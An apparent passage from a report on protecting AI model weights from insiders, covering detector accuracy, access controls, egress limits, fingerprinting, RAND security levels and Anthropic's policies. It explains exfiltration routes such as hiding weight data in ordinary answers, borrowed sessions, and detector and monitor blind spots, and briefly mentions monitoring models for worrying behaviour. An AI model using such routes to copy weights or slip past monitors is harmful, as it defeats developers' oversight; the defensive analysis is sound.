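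Chapman's case involved 68 identities at 309 companies, an average of between four and five employers per identity. Payroll or tax records could provide another check by revealing several full-time jobs under one name, although an individual employer usually cannot see them. Some people also hold two jobs honestly, and someone whose identity was stolen may appear to hold five without knowing it.

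Amazon's worker came through a staffing agency, which believed the person was in Arizona. A company that relies on an agency should find out which checks the agency made and keep a copy of the results. Otherwise it may have no picture or interview notes to compare with the person who later joins a video call. Repeating the comparison a few times a year would help detect someone who passed the interview and then gave the job to somebody else.

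### How well insider-threat detectors work

Some companies use software that learns each employee's normal behaviour and ranks unusual days for review. It may track login times, files opened, websites visited, emails and the use of external drives. Employers rarely publish records of real insider cases, so researchers often test this software on data from an invented company.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) describe how they generated the employee activity data in a widely used collection from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Software simulates thousands of employees, and the researchers add a few who misbehave according to a script. In one script, an employee who has never worked late starts logging in after hours, copies data to an external drive, uploads it to a site for leaks and then leaves the company.

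In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017), Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues tested neural networks on data from 4,000 simulated employees. On average, their best model scored malicious activity higher than about 95.5 percent of all activity. This is much better than picking employees at random, but investigators would still have a lot to review. A company that scored 4,000 employees every day and reviewed the top 4.5 percent would examine 180 people a day. With 100,000 employees, it would examine 4,500. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take 750 hours a day, or the full working day of about 94 people.

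Even that would not catch every insider. An average doesn't show the least suspicious cases, and the least suspicious insider may be the most careful one. The version that Tuor and colleagues used also has only five malicious employees. If a detector finds four of them, its measured success rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

The invented company is also simpler than a real one. Researchers know exactly who is guilty, and they designed the innocent employees' behaviour too. Real staff change teams, work late before a deadline and download hundreds of files when they replace a laptop. Ding's behaviour also differed from the script, because he took a few documents at a time over most of a year from systems he was supposed to use. A detector that does very well on the scripted cases could still rank him near the middle of all employees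 for suspicion.

Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) used a more realistic test in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*. They took records from a real company and had a team separate from the detector's designers add simulated misuse. The detector then had to distinguish this misuse from real employees' odd habits. But the added misuse was still simulated, and the company's records might have included real misuse that nobody knew about, which the test would count as innocent.

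An employer can run a similar test on its own systems by asking trusted staff to copy harmless marked files over several months. It should measure whether the software produces an alert and how many days pass before someone investigates. Google's software detected Ding's December uploads within six days, but the company did not discover the earlier ones until it had another reason to look.

### Privacy and false suspicion

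A system that combines badge, network and travel records can track employees' movements, including a medical appointment, a visit to a union office or a night spent away from home. An employer can reduce the intrusion by having software compare the records and show an investigator only the conflicts. Keystroke monitoring can likewise record when keystrokes arrive but not which keys were pressed, so it does not capture private messages or passwords.

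Deleting records quickly protects privacy, but if Google had kept transfer logs for only 90 days, its search on December 29, 2023 would have reached back only to September 30 and missed every file that Ding uploaded between May 2022 and May 2023. A reasonable compromise is to keep records of confidential files leaving the network for several years, and to delete typing and location data within weeks unless an investigation needs them.

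Investigators should ask for an explanation before they treat conflicting records as misconduct. An employee's laptop may be running a scheduled task at home while its owner is abroad, or a VPN may have made a login appear to come from the wrong country. But an interview can also miss real misconduct. When Google interviewed Ding, it got a plausible answer and a signed promise, while his other files remained undiscovered. An investigator can take the answer seriously and still check the logs, perhaps limiting access to the most sensitive files for a few days instead of suspending the person.

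These cases could also lead employers to suspect staff with Chinese or Korean names. That would be unfair, and it would have worked badly against Chapman's scheme, in which workers applied under the stolen identities of Americans. Applying the same hiring checks to every remote worker avoids singling people out and covers applicants whose names raise no suspicion.

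## Access to the weights themselves

A small number of employees can open a model's weight files or change the programs that use them. If one of them lets an outsider use their work session, in person or remotely, the outsider may be able to read, copy or run the weights. The outsider loses access when the session ends unless they have copied the weights.

### Who needs the files

Training engineers run programs that save new versions of the weights, and serving engineers run programs that load them onto the machines that handle customers' requests. Researchers who study a model's internal workings or fine-tune it (adjust its weights with further training) also need programs that read the weights. A cloud host stores the weights in its own data centres, so some of its technicians may be able to reach the machines that hold them. Outside evaluators can usually work by sending prompts, but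 they need deeper access to test what a thief could do by retraining the model.

Few of these people need to open the files themselves. When someone asks a model a question, a program on the server reads the weights, does the calculation and returns text, so a company can let people ask questions without letting them read the files. RAND, an American research institute, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. The report is still the usual starting point for work on the subject.

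### What each control records

| Control | Event it records | What it shows if an employee lends a session |
|---|---|---|
| Central inventory of copies | Someone creates, moves or deletes a copy | Nothing, unless the borrower makes a copy |
| Short list of authorised people | A manager grants, renews or removes access | Nothing; the employee is already on the list |
| Interface that returns only outputs | Each request or job, and how much it returned | Requests from the employee |
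| Two-person approval | Who asked, who approved, and for what | A request from the employee, if the action needs approval |
| Logged reads | Which account read which file, and when | A read by the employee |
| Encrypted memory | Which machine and program received the decryption key | An approved machine running an approved program |

The inventory comes first because the other controls protect only the copies that the company knows about. An attacker can steal the weights from one forgotten copy on a badly protected server. RAND warns that researchers may have copied weights to other servers inside the company, and recommends either preventing such copies or regularly searching for them.

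Authorising fewer people leaves fewer sessions that could be lent. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, at most 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. At the 1 in 1,000 risk per person used in the Mythos example, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent for 100 people and 2 percent for 20. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the weights could not be secure unless the total number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

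An output-only interface is hard to design because even a function that looks harmless can leak the model. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight from a chosen position. Anyone who can call it often enough can collect all the weights. For researchers who need more freedom, RAND suggests a server where they can run any code but take out only a small amount of data. It also describes an isolated room where they can work with the weights freely but cannot bring in or take out electronic devices. A remote operator could use the limited server through an employee's session but couldn't reach the isolated room.

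Two-person approval works only if two different people are involved. Somebody who controls two employees' laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. RAND therefore recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the weight interface takes effect, so that other staff can see and block it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), calls for technical enforcement of two-person approval, for example by splitting a cryptographic secret between two people so that neither can act alone. The general US government guidance it builds on suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

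Logs of who reads the weights contain a lot of innocent activity. If 2,000 servers each load the weights once a day, the log has 2,000 complete reads a day, and one more would not stand out by its size. A read by an employee's personal account, or by a machine outside the inventory, would be much more noticeable, especially if the company normally allows neither. The log also has to be protected from tampering by the people whose activity it records. RAND recommends a system that accepts new entries but no edits and, for stronger protection, hardware that lets data travel only one way, into the log.

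RAND also describes planting a fake copy of the weights, with an alarm on the file, on a server that no employee has reason to open. Like a decoy key, the fake copy would not catch an employee who knows which copy is real. RAND says many experts consider such decoys ineffective.

Encrypted memory protects the weights while a model is running. The serving hardware keeps the decryption key in a protected area and releases the weights only to signed, approved code. An Anthropic white paper describes two designs, one with the protection built into the AI chip and another that connects the chip to a protected area of the server's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. They also warn that operations approved separately might leak data when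 combined. Better chips would fix some of these problems, but even perfect memory protection would not stop another person from using an employee's session.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It helps because weights are large. If the files contain *S* bytes and the connection carries *r* bits a second, copying them takes

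*t* = 8*S* / *r*

Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The slower rate gives the security team far longer to notice and stop the transfer.

The real margin may be smaller. RAND advises developers to assume a thief could store each weight in only 4 bits, or benefit from stealing only part of a model, and to set limits as if the model were at most a tenth of its actual size. The right-hand column below follows that advice. The times assume the thief continuously uses the whole allowance.

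| Limit on data leaving | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers | 20 months | 2 months |
| 1 gigabyte a month for one researcher | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 gigabytes a year in total | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

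The last four limits are based on RAND's examples. The 50-gigabyte limit is 5 percent of a one-terabyte model, and RAND would enforce it in hardware, for instance with cables that cannot carry more. The researchers' quotas are harder to reconcile with RAND's suggestion that everyone with this kind of access should together be able to take out less than 1 percent of the weights a year. For a one-terabyte model that is 10 gigabytes, but a single researcher with a monthly quota of one gigabyte could take 12 in a year. Someone who gained control of all 50 accounts could take 50 gigabytes a month, and would need only two months to steal a model that could be shrunk to 100 gigabytes.

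A public service creates a larger problem because it has to send answers to customers. If a model produces a million tokens a second for all its users, at about four bytes per token, it sends out 32 megabits a second, and any lower limit would interrupt the service. At that rate, someone could copy out the weights in less than three days. This helps explain what RAND calls a heated debate among its experts about output limits. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

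Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of the problem by focusing on models that a developer uses mainly for its own research. Such a model can send out much less, for example by discarding its written reasoning and returning only a summary of the results. They acknowledge that the limit relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need, and call for other controls where they aren't.

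### Data hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls a serving machine could hide pieces of the weights in its answers to customers. A model often has several reasonable choices for its next word, and a tampered program could choose among them to encode data. The text might still read normally, so a filter that looks for gibberish would miss it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request. A tampered server then couldn't send data without a request, but an accomplice could supply the requests. The paper therefore combines this rule with checks on the requesters' identities and on the answers.

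A checker can test an answer by rerunning the same prompt on a separate machine. Models generate words partly at random, but if the developer records the seed, a number that determines the random choices, the second run should produce almost the same words. Small differences in how machines do arithmetic occasionally change a word, so the checker has to distinguish these accidental changes from deliberate ones.

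*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) does this with a running score called an e-process. The score starts at 1 and changes after each answer. Suspicious differences raise it, but if the server is honest, it does not grow on average. The chance that an honest server's score ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, so for a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the company sets the alarm at 100. The company can check the score after every answer without accumulating extra false alarms, which was a problem for Khilar's weekly tests of account groups.

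In tests on four models, the method quickly caught every simulated leak that ignored the seed. Leaks that accounted for the seed were harder to detect, and the results varied between models. Some of these leaks, which carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token, went undetected through all 250 test responses.

At 0.03 bits per token, leaking one terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, or over eight years even if the server could hide data in a million tokens every second. A 256-bit decryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, perhaps a dozen long answers. The method can make leaking the weights very slow, but it doesn't prevent the leak of a short secret, as the paper concludes. That is a reason to keep decryption keys in hardware that never releases them to the serving program.

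### Prompts sent through a colleague's session

None of this detects an outsider who only asks questions. Suppose an engineer lends a session to someone who sends 500 prompts a day and gets answers averaging 1,000 tokens. At four bytes a token, the answers total two megabytes a day. A connection limited to 1 megabit a second could carry that in 16 seconds, and more than 5,000 times as much in a day. The engineer's own work might easily use more than two megabytes a day.

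Every answer also matches a request, and rerunning the prompt produces the same text, because the server is working normally and the outsider is using the model as the interface allows. This can still matter a great deal if the model is unreleased or if the internal version lacks the public version's filters. An outsider could also use a researcher's borrowed session to start a fine-tuning job, then query the altered model without moving any weights.

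The company has to look for other signs of the extra user, such as overlapping sessions, unfamiliar subjects or remote control of the employee's laptop. These checks should work better than they do on a public endpoint, because the company knows what each employee should be working on and can ask about anything odd. But unusual activity can be innocent, since a researcher's work changes often and colleagues sometimes run jobs for one another.

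Physical rules offer a more direct defence. Under the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the network that holds the most sensitive models has no connection to the internet, and staff can reach it only from secure rooms. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present, everyone else needs an escort, and double doors admit only people who have each passed their own identity check. A laptop in someone's home could not connect to such a network, so a laptop farm would be useless against it. An employee could still memorise an outsider's question, type it in and bring back the answer, but only as fast as one person could go in and out.

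Nobody could then do this work from home. Researchers also could not type and run new code next to the weights, because all code there must first be tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites might become impractical, because large amounts of data would have to be carried between sites on encrypted discs or drives.

### Finding which copy leaked

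A developer that gives copies of a model to two cloud companies could make a different set of tiny changes to each copy's weights. If the weights later appeared on a public website, the developer could compare them with its records to identify the copy they came from. Such a fingerprint can narrow the investigation and may deter a recipient from leaking the weights, but it can't block a leak.

In a hypothetical example, a developer nudges 1,000 weights up or down in a pattern unique to each recipient's copy. A file with an unrelated pattern would match about 500 of the nudges by chance, usually between 470 and 530. An unaltered leaked copy would match all 1,000. If a thief's fine-tuning reversed 30 percent of the nudges at random, 700 would still match, far too many to be chance. If it reversed 48 percent, only about 520 would match, and the developer couldn't tell whether the file came from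 that recipient.

A developer would have to test a fingerprint against the kinds of retraining and compression that a thief would plausibly use, because real fine-tuning does not reverse marks at random. The developer would also need the stolen files to check them for the fingerprint. If the thief kept the files private and sold only the model's answers, the developer would need a different kind of mark that shows up in the model's behaviour.

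Even a perfect fingerprint only identifies which copy of the weights leaked. If 100 engineers work with the same copy, the developer still has to check the access logs to find out who leaked it, and the logs may show an employee's account when someone else was using the session. A fingerprint doesn't help if an outsider only sent prompts to the model, because there is no leaked file to examine.

### RAND's five levels

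RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account opened the weights and when; a ban on shared accounts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attackers | Weights kept only on servers; a record of copies; logs that nobody can edit |
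| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few storage locations; restricted interfaces; approval by several people for copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Limits on output built into hardware; encrypted memory; a delay before code changes |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; nobody works alone |

RAND's security levels cover insiders only from SL3. RAND says SL2 does not cover them, even though they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. A company could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still have little chance of noticing an employee who lends out a session. The ban on shared accounts, which appears at SL1, does not by itself detect violations.

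In *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published in May 2025, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4. If that was right, many laboratories were just reaching the level at which defence against insiders begins. The speaker stressed that the companies do not publish this information, and the guess is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of how secure any laboratory is now.

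RAND wrote in a 2024 report that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Nevo, who led that report, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo also writes that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have fewer resources than states.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip designs. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. The draft states that being listed does not imply endorsement, and their involvement does not show that either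 company meets the standard.

The draft's plan for vetting staff is more tentative than its plan for securing buildings. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with background checks and monitoring increasing at each level, but leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough to counter a foreign intelligence service. It suggests that companies may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or new legal powers. Until that is settled, requiring two people for each important action partly substitutes for knowing whether either of them is trustworthy.

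### What Anthropic has promised

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models at the time, including two-person approval for access to weights, a list of programs allowed to run on staff computers, and "preliminary" egress limits. It aimed these mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In the accompanying report, Anthropic conceded that its first attempt would almost certainly not be perfect.

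The policy in force at that time was meant to stop attacks by ordinary employees but not by "sophisticated insiders", a term that covered people who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Those employees' sessions would be the most useful to an outsider. The size of the group depends on how one reads the definition. Very few people may have permission to open the weights, but many more might be able to reach the machines that process them, especially if the count includes staff at cloud companies.

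Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two differ greatly on insiders. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer have security roughly equal to SL4 once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Developers should also be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not do catastrophic harm. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own.

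Its plans for that stage include research into unusually strong security and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or the models themselves. Such a system might detect that the activity in an engineer's session had begun to look like someone else's. The collected logs would also form a detailed record of employees' work, which would itself need strict protection.

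Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched the planned security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that the company describes such goals as "no hard commitments" but accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

Published policies show what a company intends to do, not how often its controls detect misuse. Anthropic's risk reports come closer because they describe the controls in operation, but a company can assess only the risks it has thought of. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a later report in which Anthropic corrected its first, from February 2026, which had not considered the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. On those platforms, a few contractors had exploited a flaw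 to get an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The published account describes people using the models, not copying the weights, but it shows that a route can stay open even when a company has many controls elsewhere.

Companies could produce better evidence by testing themselves. RAND recommends hiring outside teams, giving them employee credentials and asking them to get past the controls. It also suggests running software inside the protected network that repeatedly tries to send data out. Most such tests concern theft of the files, so a company would have to add exercises in which one trusted employee secretly works through another's session for a week. If the security team noticed 27 of 30 exercises, its estimated detection rate would be 90 percent, with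 a plausible range of roughly 73 to 98 percent. Even if the team noticed all of 20 exercises, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent.
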